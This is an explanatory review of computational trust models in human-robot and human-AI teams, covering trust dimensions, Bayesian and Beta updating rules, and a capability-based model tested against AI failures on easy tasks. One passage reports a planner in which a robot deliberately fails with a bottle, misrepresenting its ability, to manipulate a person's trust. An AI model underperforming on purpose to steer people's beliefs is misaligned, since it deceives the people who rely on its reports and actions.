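# Modelling trust in artificial agents: capability-based accounts and their limits

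## What a trust model describes and where its dimensions come from

In research on human-robot teams, a trust model describes how far one member of a team relies, or ought to rely, on another for a given task. Some models list the qualities in a partner that lead people to trust it. Others are computational and turn a record of what the partner has done into a number that a robot can use in planning. Researchers first developed the concept for trust between people, then adapted it to automation such as autopilots and plant controllers, and later to robots that act with some autonomy. Much of the vocabulary comes from the work on trust between people and may not fit autopilots, which have no motives.

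### Trust, reliance and calibration

Suppose a firefighter and a wheeled robot are searching a damaged building for survivors and divide the rooms between them. Whichever one searches a room either finds the people in it or misses them. When the robot searches the east stairwell, the firefighter is the *trustor*, the party that relies on the other, and the robot is the *trustee*, the party relied on. When the firefighter searches the basement, the roles reverse, because the robot's plan now depends on the firefighter's search.

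*Reliance* is behaviour, such as the firefighter leaving the stairwell to the robot and not searching it again. *Trust* underlies that kind of choice, and can be an attitude in the firefighter or a computed value in the robot. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the trustee. Whether the robot's sensors can detect a person under rubble does not depend on what the firefighter believes about them.

How much people rely on a system often differs from how much they trust it. The firefighter may leave the stairwell to a robot she distrusts because she has no time to climb it herself. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) criticise studies that equate programmers' trust in a coding assistant with the rate at which they accept its output. They point out that many developers distrust the accuracy of these assistants and use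 them anyway.

*Calibration* is the match between trust and trustworthiness. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define overtrust as trust that exceeds what a system can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. Overtrust leads to misuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also describe trust by its resolution, which is how finely it follows differences in capability, and its specificity, which is whether it attaches to a particular function or to the machine as a whole. A firefighter who trusts "the robot" without distinguishing between its thermal camera and its map has trust of low specificity.

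Trust can be well calibrated by luck. Baltes and colleagues explain that philosophers therefore distinguish well-grounded trust, which matches the trustee's actual trustworthiness, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. For example, a forged test report could justify the firefighter's trust in an untrustworthy robot.

The firefighter needs to know more about the robot than its error rate. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes two ways a robot can strain trust when it joins a human team to search hazardous places. It may make a mistake, or it may pursue, or seem to pursue, priorities that conflict with the team's interest, and either could result in a missed survivor.

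### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control the other. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. People who are not vulnerable to each other can cooperate without trust. For example, an employee may work smoothly with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish any harm the colleague did.

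Predictability is not enough for trust either. A superior who always punishes people for bringing bad news is entirely predictable, and that is why nobody risks bringing any. Mayer and colleagues also limit their definition to trustees whom the trustor perceives as acting "with volition". A colleague clearly meets this condition, but it is debatable whether a robot does.

They then name three grounds on which a trustor judges a trustee trustworthy.

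*Ability* is the set of skills that give the trustee influence within a specific domain. For example, a firm may trust a technical specialist to do an analysis but not to make the first call to an important customer.

*Benevolence* is the extent to which the trustor believes the trustee wants to do good to the trustor, apart from any selfish profit motive. The standard example is a mentor who helps a protégé even though nobody requires or rewards it. Benevolence in this sense is an attachment to a particular person, so it is narrower than good intentions in general.

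*Integrity* is the trustor's perception that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. A manager whose actions match her words gives evidence of integrity. Consistency is not enough, though, because a person who consistently pursues profit at any cost has integrity in this sense only for a trustor who accepts that principle.

The three dimensions can vary independently, as the mentor example shows. A mentor who knows the profession and office politics is able to help, but may not do so. A mentor with ability and a spotless reputation may feel no attachment to the protégé, and may use the protégé's confession of past mistakes in whatever way serves the company. A well-meaning mentor without ability may tell the wrong person about those mistakes and damage the protégé's career.

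Mayer and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a continuum and do not say how weak one ground for trust can be before trust fails. Their hard case is a capable manager who is dishonest with others but repeatedly favours one employee, who must wonder how long the favour will last. Whether the employee trusts the manager depends partly on the employee's propensity to trust, a stable trait that differs from person to person. They also expect integrity to matter most at first, because reputation and observation supply early evidence of it, and benevolence to matter more as the two parties deal with each other.

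### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See adapted this scheme to a person relying on automation, using three bases of trust that Lee and Neville Moray proposed in 1992. *Performance*, which corresponds to ability, is what the automation does, including its reliability and its record so far. *Process*, which corresponds to integrity, is how it works, specifically whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. *Purpose*, which takes the place of benevolence, is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

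In the damaged building, performance is the robot's record in the rooms it has already searched. Process is how it finds people, which is by their body heat. From this the firefighter can infer that it will do badly beside a burning wall, even if it has never failed there. Purpose is what its makers meant it for, which was earthquakes, not fires. Each kind of information supports inferences about the others, and Lee and See argue that trust based on several of them is more robust than trust based on one.

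Lee and See partly acknowledge that the translation loses something. They consider loyalty, benevolence and shared values the most central elements of trust between people, but automation "lacks intentionality", so they substitute the designers' intentions for the machine's own. Purpose is also the same for every operator, whereas a mentor's benevolence is directed at one protégé. Purpose also depends in part on the user. If someone sends a robot into a fire it was never meant for, its purpose score falls although the robot hasn't changed.

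Integrity also loses part of its meaning. Mayer and colleagues ask whether the trustor can accept the trustee's principles, while Lee and See ask whether the algorithm is appropriate and capable. A search routine that skips the rooms where survival is least likely may be an excellent way to find the most people in an hour, but the firefighter may still reject that rule.

Finally, trust in machines lacks the symmetry of trust between people. People who work together are each aware of the other's behaviour, intentions and trust, and one may behave well to earn a favourable response. According to Lee and See, no such exchange occurs between people and machines. Robots that estimate a person's trust and adjust their behaviour to raise or lower it have since restored some of this symmetry.

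Later authors have drawn the correspondence differently. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) equates ability with a robot's reliability and expertise, benevolence with its warmth and manner of communicating, and integrity with its transparency and predictability. Lee and See, however, had placed predictability under performance, and Mayer and colleagues had argued that consistency does not amount to integrity, since a trustee may be consistently self-serving. A finding about a robot's "integrity" may therefore concern little more than whether people could predict its behaviour, and one about its "benevolence" may concern its tone of voice.

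### Competence and willingness

A separate line of work began with software agents that have goals and delegate tasks to one another. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) describes trust as a mental state made up of beliefs, held by an agent with a goal. The trustor must believe that the trustee can do the task (*competence*) and will do it (*disposition*). The trustor must also believe that it needs the trustee, or at least does better with the trustee than without (*dependence*).

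When the trustee is an agent with goals, believing in its disposition means believing in its *willingness*, that is, believing that it has decided on the action and intends to carry it out. Castelfranchi and Falcone add *persistence*, meaning that the intention is stable enough to survive conflicts, and *self-confidence*, since a trustee that does not know it can do a task is hard to rely on. Philosophers also treat competence and willingness as parts of trust. Baltes and colleagues cite an analysis by Carolyn McLeod in which trust requires relying on both in the other party, as well as being vulnerable to betrayal. People apply the distinction to robots too. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports that participants who saw a robot fail to help at critical moments doubted its willingness as well as its capability.

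Castelfranchi and Falcone were arguing against a simpler view. The sociologist Diego Gambetta had held that to trust someone is to think it probable enough that the person will act to our benefit, or at least not to our harm, for us to consider cooperating. The economist Oliver Williamson replied that the word "trust" then adds nothing to the calculation of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone grant that Williamson would be right if trust were only a probability, and deny that it is. They do give trust a degree, as a product of the strengths of several beliefs, which they assume to be independent:

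degree of trust = opportunity × ability × "will do", where "will do" = intention × persistence

Suppose that the opportunity is certain, and that one trustee scores 0.9 for ability and 0.6 for "will do" while another scores 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying the scores gives 0.54 for both, but the two trustees need different remedies. Training might improve the second but would not help the first, whose motives or competing commitments need attention. The remedy also depends on whether the cause is inside or outside the trustee. A crowbar would help an excellent searcher facing a blocked door, but not a careless searcher in an open room.

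This argument from remedies is the stronger of the two that Castelfranchi and Falcone offer. Their other argument is that trustors differ in personality and rules of thumb, so a trustor may decide differently at the same overall probability depending on what makes it up. This describes how some trustors choose, but it gives no reason why a trustor who must pick a partner once, and who loses equally from any kind of failure, should prefer one partner to the other when the overall probability is 0.54 for both.

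*Artificial Trust as a Tool in Human-AI Teams* (Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, 2022) compares the three schemes and notes the setting each came from. The table follows that comparison and separates skill from the other dimensions.

| Scheme | Original setting | Skill | Conduct and motive | Also considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | People in organisations | Ability | Integrity, benevolence | The trustor's propensity to trust |
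| Lee and See | A person relying on automation | Performance | Process, purpose | Individual, organisational and cultural context |
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | Software agents with goals | Competence | Willingness, persistence | The trustor's dependence on the trustee |

The entries in a column differ in meaning. Process gives an operator as much information about a machine's skill as about its conduct. Willingness is a prediction of what the trustee will do, while benevolence and integrity are among the possible reasons for that prediction. A colleague may also be willing because the job pays well.

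### Natural trust, artificial trust and the probability of success

In most of this work, the trustor is a person. *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the terms *natural trust* for a human's trust and *artificial trust* for a robot's. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 101 papers, instead uses "natural trust" for the robot's estimate of how far another agent trusts it. The review's example of artificial trust is a robot that helps someone set a table. If the person keeps dropping dishes, the robot trusts them less to carry dishes, and it offers to carry the dishes itself and leave the cutlery to them.

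In a human-AI team, the humans and the AI each need to judge how far to trust the other. *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* (Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues, 2024) describes nurses who work with an AI system that recommends treatment. The nurses must judge when its recommendations are reliable, and the system must estimate which nurse is still fit to do the task in an emergency after a night shift.

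The two kinds of model answer to different standards. A model of natural trust succeeds if it predicts what the person thinks or does, mistakes included. For artificial trust the target is the trustee's real trustworthiness. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, write the trust of agent *x* in agent *y* as a belief:

T(*x*, *y*) = B*ₓ*(TW*ᵧ*(*x*))

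Here TW*ᵧ*(*x*) is the trustworthiness of *y* towards *x*, and trust is appropriate when *x*'s belief about *y*'s trustworthiness matches it. Trustworthiness is relative to *x* because benevolence and integrity, unlike ability, depend on who is relying on *y*. For example, a driver may follow one driving assistant's instructions and ignore another's, which makes the driver more trustworthy towards the first even though the driver is equally skilled with both.

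Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help a person achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Mayer and colleagues define it as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) connects the two by proposing that a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk to form the intention. For example, drivers may say that they trust their navigation system and still keep to the usual road. Calibration therefore does not guarantee a good decision, since a driver can judge the system accurately but misjudge how the usual road would have turned out.

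Azevedo-Sa and colleagues define trust differently, as the probability that an agent will succeed at a task, which they derive from beliefs about the agent's capabilities and from the demands of the task. A robot can compute this kind of capability-based measure and compare it across partners, but the measure doesn't account for the stakes. A 90 per cent chance of finding anyone present may be good enough for an empty storeroom and far too low for a nursery, so deciding whether to rely on the agent also requires a judgement of risk.

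Researchers disagree about whether a trust model needs to describe more than an agent's ability to perform a task. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues consider performance-based models suited to people's trust in robots, but argue that a robot's trust in a person must also account for qualities such as honesty, benevolence and integrity, which they propose adding as further "capabilities". Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker hypothesize that capabilities alone provide too few dimensions. Vinanzi and colleagues go further and want trust models in general to move beyond static measures of performance.

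An estimate of capability may be enough to predict whether a person will rely on a robot, but not enough to show whether either should rely on the other.

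## How capability-based models compute trust

The simplest way for a robot to compute trust in a partner is to take the share of the partner's past attempts that succeeded. If a firefighter has found everyone present in 18 of the last 20 rooms, the robot's trust for the next room is 0.9. This share predicts natural trust badly, because people do not weigh successes and failures equally. It also covers only tasks like those on record, and a firefighter who searches rooms well may be unable to lift a beam. Early models dealt with how people weigh a record, and later ones with how trust carries over to new tasks.

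### Trust from a record of performance

OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, estimates how much a supervisor trusts a robot from moment to moment. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes the experiments behind it, in which a simulated drone used a camera to follow coastlines, roads and forest paths while a person watched and could take over the steering.

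The model is a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a chain of probability estimates where each depends on the one before it and on the evidence that has arrived since. OPTIMo cuts the flight into windows of a few seconds and computes, for each window, a probability distribution over the supervisor's trust on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts with a prediction from the drone's performance:

expected trust = previous trust + *a* + *b* × performance + *d* × change in performance

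The drone measures its performance by how often its software fails to produce a steering command. The constant *a* is a steady drift in trust, *b* is the effect of the drone's current performance, and *d* is the effect of any change in performance since the previous window. Supervisors differ in all three, so Xu trains the model separately for each supervisor.

This prediction leaves a range of possible trust levels, which the supervisor's behaviour then narrows. A supervisor who seizes the controls probably has low trust or has just lost some, so high values become less probable. But if the target has just changed from one boundary to another, the supervisor had a reason to steer that is unrelated to trust, and the model accounts for this. Supervisors can also press a button to report that they have gained or lost trust, and they rate their trust on a scale after each session.

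In Xu's data, trust ratings varied strongly with who the supervisor was and how often that person had intervened, but only weakly with the robot's own count of its failures (p = 0.08). When supervisors repeated a route, they intervened about as often as before but gave different trust ratings, so a model based only on the current situation would have missed part of the change in trust.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, predict trust from the robot's successes and failures, with only occasional reports from the person. They represent trust by a Beta distribution, a probability distribution on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. These work as running totals of good and bad experience:

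after a success, α increases by *s*

after a failure, β increases by *f*

predicted trust = α / (α + β)

The model therefore has four parameters for each person: the starting values of α and β, which represent the person's attitude before the first task, and the gains *s* and *f*.

Suppose α is 60, β is 40, *s* is 20 and *f* is 50. Trust starts at 0.60. A success raises it to 80/120, or 0.67, while a failure lowers it to 60/150, or 0.40. After long experience with the robot, α and β might be 600 and 400. Trust is again 0.60, but a success now raises it only to 0.61 and a failure lowers it only to 0.57. The rule reproduces two findings from earlier experiments, that failures usually lower trust more than successes raise it and that trust becomes more stable with experience.

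The level at which it settles need not match the robot's reliability. If the robot succeeds with a constant probability *r*, trust approaches

*r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

If a robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time, trust converges on 18/23, or 0.78, with the gains in the example. This person will keep undertrusting the robot however long they work together. Trust would converge on 0.90 only if *s* and *f* were equal, and Guo and Yang found that *f* was larger for most of their participants. Unequal gains therefore suit a model of natural trust but not one of artificial trust.

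The data came from 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission, steering four drones and checking the drones' threat reports. The drones were right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Guo and Yang predicted each person's trust using data from the other 38, the person's own trust reports on the first ten trials and one further report every ten trials. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a time-series model by John Lee and Neville Moray and 0.139 for OPTIMo. To make the comparison equal, Guo and Yang had removed the supervisor's interventions from OPTIMo's inputs. The result shows that the Beta rule makes better use of a performance record, but not that it beats the full OPTIMo, since interventions were the best evidence of trust in Xu's own data.

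The Beta model also depends on people's reports of their trust. Its error was 0.059 when they reported on every second trial and 0.085 when they reported on every twenty-fifth. The model did not fit some people at all. Four participants, whom Guo and Yang call disbelievers, reported almost no trust throughout, whatever the drones did. Others, whom they call oscillators, had trust that kept swinging when the model predicted it would settle.

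They list several assumptions that later work has relaxed or could relax: the robot's ability stays constant, every task ends in either success or failure, and the person learns the result at once. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) replaces the success-or-failure result with a continuous score at each moment of the task, so trust can fall while a robot is still fumbling with an object. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta rule to teams of several people and robots. When one firefighter tells another how much she trusts a drone, the listener's trust in the drone moves towards hers. The size of the change depends on the gap between their trust levels and on how much the listener trusts her. The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully.

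A recent model adds more of the person and the situation. Alzahrani and Ahmad (2025), in *The Architecture of Trust*, take six inputs. Two are questionnaires, one on the person's general tendency to trust and one on trust in the present situation, and their average sets the starting value. The other four come from the interaction:

- the robot's performance;
- the person's control, meaning whether they overrode the robot;
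- the level of risk;
- the gap between the number of failures expected and the number that occurred.

The last four produce a score for the person's experience. After each interaction, trust moves a quarter of the way towards that score.

Alzahrani and Ahmad tested the model on 25 people who played a card-matching game over four sessions. A small humanoid robot gave them advice that was right about 80 per cent of the time. The correlation between modelled and self-reported trust was 0.231, so the two shared about 5 per cent of their variance. Modelled trust rose from 0.68 to 0.74 over the four sessions, while participants' own ratings stayed near 0.68. Alzahrani and Ahmad suggest that questionnaires may miss subtle changes, but the model may equally have been wrong that trust rose.

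The formula gives some reason to doubt the model. Its main term multiplies both performance and risk by control, which is zero whenever the player follows the advice. Bad advice that the player follows therefore lowers trust only through the count of unexpected failures. That count ignores whether the robot failed more or less often than the player expected, so failing less often than expected also lowers trust.

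### What a robot does with the number

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a trust estimate into a robot's planning. A robot arm and a person clear a table holding three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the arm reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and take the object. The team earns three points if the robot clears the glass, loses nine if it breaks the glass, and gets nothing if the person steps in. There is no penalty for dropping a bottle.

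These points account for the stakes, which a probability of success alone leaves out. The robot gains three points if it succeeds with the glass and loses nine if it fails, so letting it take the glass gains points on average only if its chance of success exceeds 75 per cent, where the expected gain (3 × 0.75) equals the expected loss (9 × 0.25). The can gains two points or loses four, so its threshold is 67 per cent. The bottle has no threshold. A person who thinks the robot has a 70 per cent chance of success with either object should let it take the can but stop it from taking the glass.

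The robot cannot observe trust, so it estimates trust from whether the person steps in. It then uses the estimate to plan with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard technique for planning when some relevant information is hidden. A planner that ignored trust went straight for the glass, which was worth the most, and people with low trust stopped it. The planner that estimated trust cleared the bottles first and took the glass once trust had risen. In tests with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot arm, people stepped in less often with the second planner.

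Chen and colleagues also considered a robot that was likely to break the glass. When its partner trusted it too much, the robot's best plan was to fail with a bottle on purpose, so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. The deliberate failure corrected the person's trust in the robot's handling of the glass by misrepresenting its ability to handle bottles.

These models represent trust as a single number that depends on performance, partly because the researchers left out other grounds for trust. Chen and colleagues reason that the person and the robot share the same measure of success, and assume that people will not expect the robot to deceive them. In a tutorial for participants, Xu distinguished trust in a robot's performance from trust in its intentions, then asked them to disregard intentions. We therefore cannot conclude from the models' good fit that people care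 only about capability.

### Carrying trust to a new task

A single trust value works as long as the robot keeps doing the same job. The drones in Guo and Yang's data looked for threats in a hundred pictures, and α and β record how often they were right but not which task they were doing. If one of the drones then has to land on a roof, the model can only apply the old value or start over.

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues studied how people's trust in a robot carries over from one task to another. The 32 participants either watched a real robot pick up objects and move around a mock apartment, or sat in a virtual-reality car that parked and drove itself. They first sorted twelve tasks by type and difficulty. They then rated their trust in the robot for three of the tasks on a seven-point scale, watched it succeed or fail at two others, and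 rated their trust again.

Trust transferred mostly between tasks of the same type. After people had watched the household robot, their trust in it for a new task differed from their trust for the observed task by an average of 0.28 points if the new task was of the same type and 1.78 points if it was of a different type. A general questionnaire about trust in the robot missed much of this variation. Its scores correlated at 0.93 or more with trust for tasks similar in type and difficulty to those observed, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust for tasks of another type.

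The difficulty of the manoeuvre also affected how trust spread. People who saw the car succeed at a hard manoeuvre extended their trust to easier ones more readily than people who saw it succeed at an easy manoeuvre extended theirs to harder ones. The gaps in trust were 1.25 and 2.43 points respectively. After a failure, distrust seemed to spread more to harder tasks than to easier ones, but that result did not reach the significance level the researchers had set.

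Soh and colleagues then replaced the single trust value with a function that takes a task and returns a trust value for it. They used a standard language tool to turn task descriptions such as "pick and place a lemon" into lists of 50 numbers, with similar lists for similarly worded tasks. A success or failure at one task changed trust most for the tasks with the most similar lists. They built one version from Bayesian statistics, one from a neural network and one that combined the two. On household tasks it had not been trained on, the combined version had an average error of 0.156, against 0.195 for a single-value model with an update like OPTIMo's. For driving tasks the errors were 0.163 and 0.222.

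A task's wording is a weak guide to what the task demands. One trained model was given data from a robot that had navigated around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon. It predicted plausible trust values of 0.86 for "go to the table" and 0.61 for "pick up a banana", but it also predicted 0.83 for "navigate to the moon", which the robot could not do.

### Capabilities and requirements on one scale

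Azevedo-Sa and colleagues avoid this problem by describing tasks through the capabilities they require. They score the trustee and the task on the same list of capabilities, each from 0 to 1. The possible scores form a square for two capabilities, a cube for three, and a *capability hypercube* for more. The trustee is a point in this space, given by its level *c* in each capability. The task is another point, given by the minimum level *q* it requires in each.

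For each capability, an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid gives the chance that the trustee's level is enough:

chance = [1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*q* − *c*)))]^*z*

The constant *k* sets how sharply the chance changes near the requirement. Values of the constant *z* above 1 lower the whole curve. With *k* = 10 and *z* = 1, the chance is 0.88 if the trustee's level exceeds the requirement by 0.2, 0.5 if the two are equal, and 0.12 if the trustee falls short by 0.2.

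The model multiplies the chances of meeting each requirement to get the probability of success at the whole task. If a task has two requirements, a trustee that exceeds both by 0.2 has a probability of about 0.78 (0.88 × 0.88). One that exceeds the first by 0.2 but misses the second by 0.2 has a probability of about 0.10, because strength in one capability cannot make up for weakness in another. This suits driving, where a fast computer is no use if the car's sensors don't work, but it suits some other tasks less well. In a search, for example, a slow firefighter can compensate by knowing the building.

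Multiplication also lowers the trust value when capabilities are described in more detail. A trustee that exceeds each of ten requirements by 0.2 gets a trust value of only 0.28. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues note that the product shrinks quickly as capabilities are added and recommend computing with logarithms, which keeps the arithmetic stable but doesn't raise the result. A modeller who splits "sensing" into five narrower skills will therefore get a lower trust value for the same car unless they also refit the constants.

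The trustor does not know the trustee's true levels and has only a belief about them, in the form of a probability distribution. Trust is the probability of success averaged over that belief:

trust = ∫ P(success | *c*) × belief(*c*) d*c*

At first the trustor knows nothing, so the belief for each capability is uniform between a lower bound *L* = 0 and an upper bound *U* = 1. Each observed task then moves at most one bound, depending on where the task's requirement falls.

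| Result | Requirement below *L* | Requirement between *L* and *U* | Requirement above *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | No change | *L* rises to the requirement | *U* rises to the requirement |
| Failure | *L* falls to the requirement | *U* falls to the requirement | No change |

Results that the trustor expected change nothing, results in the uncertain middle narrow the range, and surprising results widen it.

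For a robot trustor, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues make *k* very large, which turns the curve into a step. The trustee succeeds if its level meets the requirement and fails if it doesn't. The only remaining uncertainty is about the trustee's level, and since the belief is uniform, the chance that the level is high enough falls in a straight line between the two bounds:

- 1 if *q* is at or below *L*;
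- (*U* − *q*) / (*U* − *L*) if *q* lies between *L* and *U*;
- 0 if *q* is at or above *U*.

Trust is the product of these values over all capabilities.

Suppose the robot in the damaged building scores tasks by how much climbing and lifting they require, and starts with no knowledge of the firefighter. She succeeds at a task that requires 0.4 in climbing and 0.2 in lifting, which raises the robot's lower bounds on her capabilities to those values. She then fails at a task that requires 0.8 in climbing and 0.9 in lifting, which lowers the upper bounds to those values. The robot's belief is now uniform from 0.4 to 0.8 for her climbing and from 0.2 to 0.9 for her lifting. The next task requires 0.6 in climbing and 0.55 in lifting. The chance that she can climb well enough is (0.8 − 0.6)/(0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5, and the chance that she can lift enough is (0.9 − 0.55)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5. Trust is the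 product of the two, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

This value is too low, even on the model's own assumptions. The firefighter's failure shows that her climbing was below 0.8 or her lifting was below 0.9, but the update lowers both bounds as if both abilities had fallen short. An exact calculation by Bayes' rule, with the same uniform starting belief and the same step, excludes only the case in which both were sufficient. It gives 0.16/0.46, or about 0.35, and the difference could change who gets the task.

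The error can be worse. Suppose she next fails to lift a very heavy beam, a task that requires 0.1 in climbing and 0.95 in lifting. The lifting requirement is above the upper bound for her lifting, so the robot's belief about her lifting does not change. The climbing requirement is below the lower bound for her climbing, so that bound falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and the robot trusts her less to climb because she could not lift the beam.

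Azevedo-Sa and colleagues also offer a slower method for robots that keep long records. It groups past tasks by their requirements, calculates the share of successes in each group, and chooses the bounds whose predicted trust comes closest to those shares, so a single odd result has little influence. They used this method in a computer simulation to test the robot as trustor. They gave an imaginary trustee fixed levels in two unnamed capabilities and generated random tasks, making success likely when the trustee met both requirements and unlikely otherwise. The estimates approached the true levels as the number of tasks grew. The method can therefore recover the levels of a trustee that behaves as the model assumes, but the simulation did not test whether real trustees behave that way.

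### The test with human trustors

The test of natural trust used 284 people recruited online in the United States. They read descriptions of four driving tasks and rated how much each required of an automated vehicle's *sensing* (the accuracy of its sensors) and *processing* (the speed and performance of its computers). They then watched videos of 20 to 30 seconds in which a simulated vehicle succeeded or failed at three of the tasks. After each video, they rated their trust in the vehicle by how strongly they agreed that it would succeed at the fourth task, which they never saw.

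The researchers fitted the model to data from most participants and predicted the ratings of the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every participant's ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean absolute error was 0.196, a little over one step on the seven-point scale participants used. The error was 0.220 for Soh and colleagues' Bayesian model and 0.280 for a single-value model similar to OPTIMo.

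The capability model received each participant's own ratings of what the tasks required, while Soh and colleagues' model received only the wording of the task descriptions, and the single-value model received no information about the tasks. The 0.024 improvement over Soh and colleagues' model may therefore come from the extra ratings as much as from the equations. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues acknowledge that needing these ratings is a drawback, since the ratings are subjective and people may give them inconsistently.

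The experiment covered sensing and processing, which are both matters of performance, but not honesty or benevolence, which Azevedo-Sa and colleagues would also count as capabilities. The update would not distinguish a failure caused by dishonesty from one caused by a poor sensor. Participants had nothing at risk and no choice to make, so the experiment measured what they expected of the vehicle and not whether they would have relied on it.

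### Does success on a hard task imply success on easier ones?

Every step of the model depends on the assumption that an agent that succeeds at a task is more likely to succeed at less demanding ones, and an agent that fails is more likely to fail at more demanding ones. This assumption, called monotonicity, lets the model estimate trust for many tasks from a few observations. After the firefighter climbs at level 0.4, the robot trusts her with every climb below that level without having seen any of them.

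Participants in a study by Soh and colleagues extended trust from hard tasks to easier ones, which supports the assumption as a description of how people trust. But a robot deciding whether to trust another agent needs the assumption to hold for that agent's real abilities, and current AI systems often succeed at hard tasks but fail at easier ones.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models fail some of these questions even though models of the same generation have reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of a university programming contest. The questions come in families of four close variants,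 so that the test can measure whether a model is right every time as well as whether it can be right.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 86 per cent. When one correct answer in several tries was enough, all five scored 100 per cent. A trustor who sees one of these models succeed would be right to conclude that it has the capability, but the model could still fail on the next attempt.

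Some of the drop is arithmetic, because four independent answers that each have a 97 per cent chance of being right will all be right only 89 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions partly for how surprising it would be if a leading model failed them, so the scores do not show how often AI systems fail at easy tasks in general. A 97 per cent success rate is also compatible with the mild form of the assumption, that success is more likely at easier tasks.

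The step used for robot trustors sets trust at exactly 1 for any task below the lower bound, so it does not allow for occasional slips at trivial tasks. The smooth curve for human trustors has a similar fault, because it approaches 1 as capability exceeds the requirement. OPTIMo allows for slips only in trust reports, where it includes a constant error rate for supervisors who press the wrong button. A similar constant in the capability model would cap trust at, for example, 0.97 for even the easiest task.

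The rule for updating the bounds works especially badly when a trustee fails an easy task. Suppose the robot estimates that a trustee's capability lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and the trustee fails a task that requires only 0.1. The lower bound drops to 0.1, but trust for the failed task remains 1 because the task's requirement is not above that bound. If the trustee fails the same task again, the upper bound also drops to 0.1, and trust falls to zero for everything harder, including tasks at which the trustee has already succeeded. The slower method, which fits the bounds to the whole record, would avoid these jumps, but it would still have to use a single range to represent a trustee that is good at hard tasks and unreliable at easy ones.

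Some gaps are larger than those on Kelly and colleagues' test. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 per cent, and Claude Fable 5, which did very well on tests of reasoning and coding, solved 3.5 per cent.

A defender of the capability model can reply that these results do not contradict it. In the model, one task is easier than another only if it requires no more of any capability. Counting loops requires much less reasoning than proving a theorem but more vision, so success at the proof does not imply success at the counting. The evidence partly supports this reply. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and letting models reason for longer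 helped much less with pictures than with text. A separate score for vision would explain much of the pattern.

Someone must still choose the capabilities before the failures occur and judge how much of each a task requires. People judge this by what they find hard, so they would give counting loops a low vision requirement because they can do it almost without effort. Each added capability also requires more observations and lowers the product. Adding capabilities does little to account for inconsistency among close variants, either. Any sensible list would give four near-identical questions about coffee mugs the same requirements, so the model must predict the same chance of success for all four.

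People also have stable gaps in abilities that a trustor would take for granted. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered simple everyday questions and later retook some they had got wrong. A person who had missed a question was 3.84 times as likely to miss it the second time, so the errors were not just lapses of attention. The difference between people and machines is also shrinking on some tests. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles in text, nine people averaged 83.7 per cent, and the test's makers have struck out their claim that this beats every AI model.

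When the assumption fails, a model of natural trust is useful in a different way. Someone who has watched an AI system solve a difficult problem will probably trust it with an easy one, and a model built on the same assumption will predict that trust correctly even where it is misplaced. A robot could use the prediction to warn a partner who is about to trust too much.

There is no such benefit for artificial trust. If a robot cannot assume that a partner who succeeds at hard tasks will also succeed at easier ones, it has to observe the partner at each kind of task separately. It then has to rely on the single-task records that the capability model was meant to replace.

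## Why success and failure do not reveal what a trustee is trying to do

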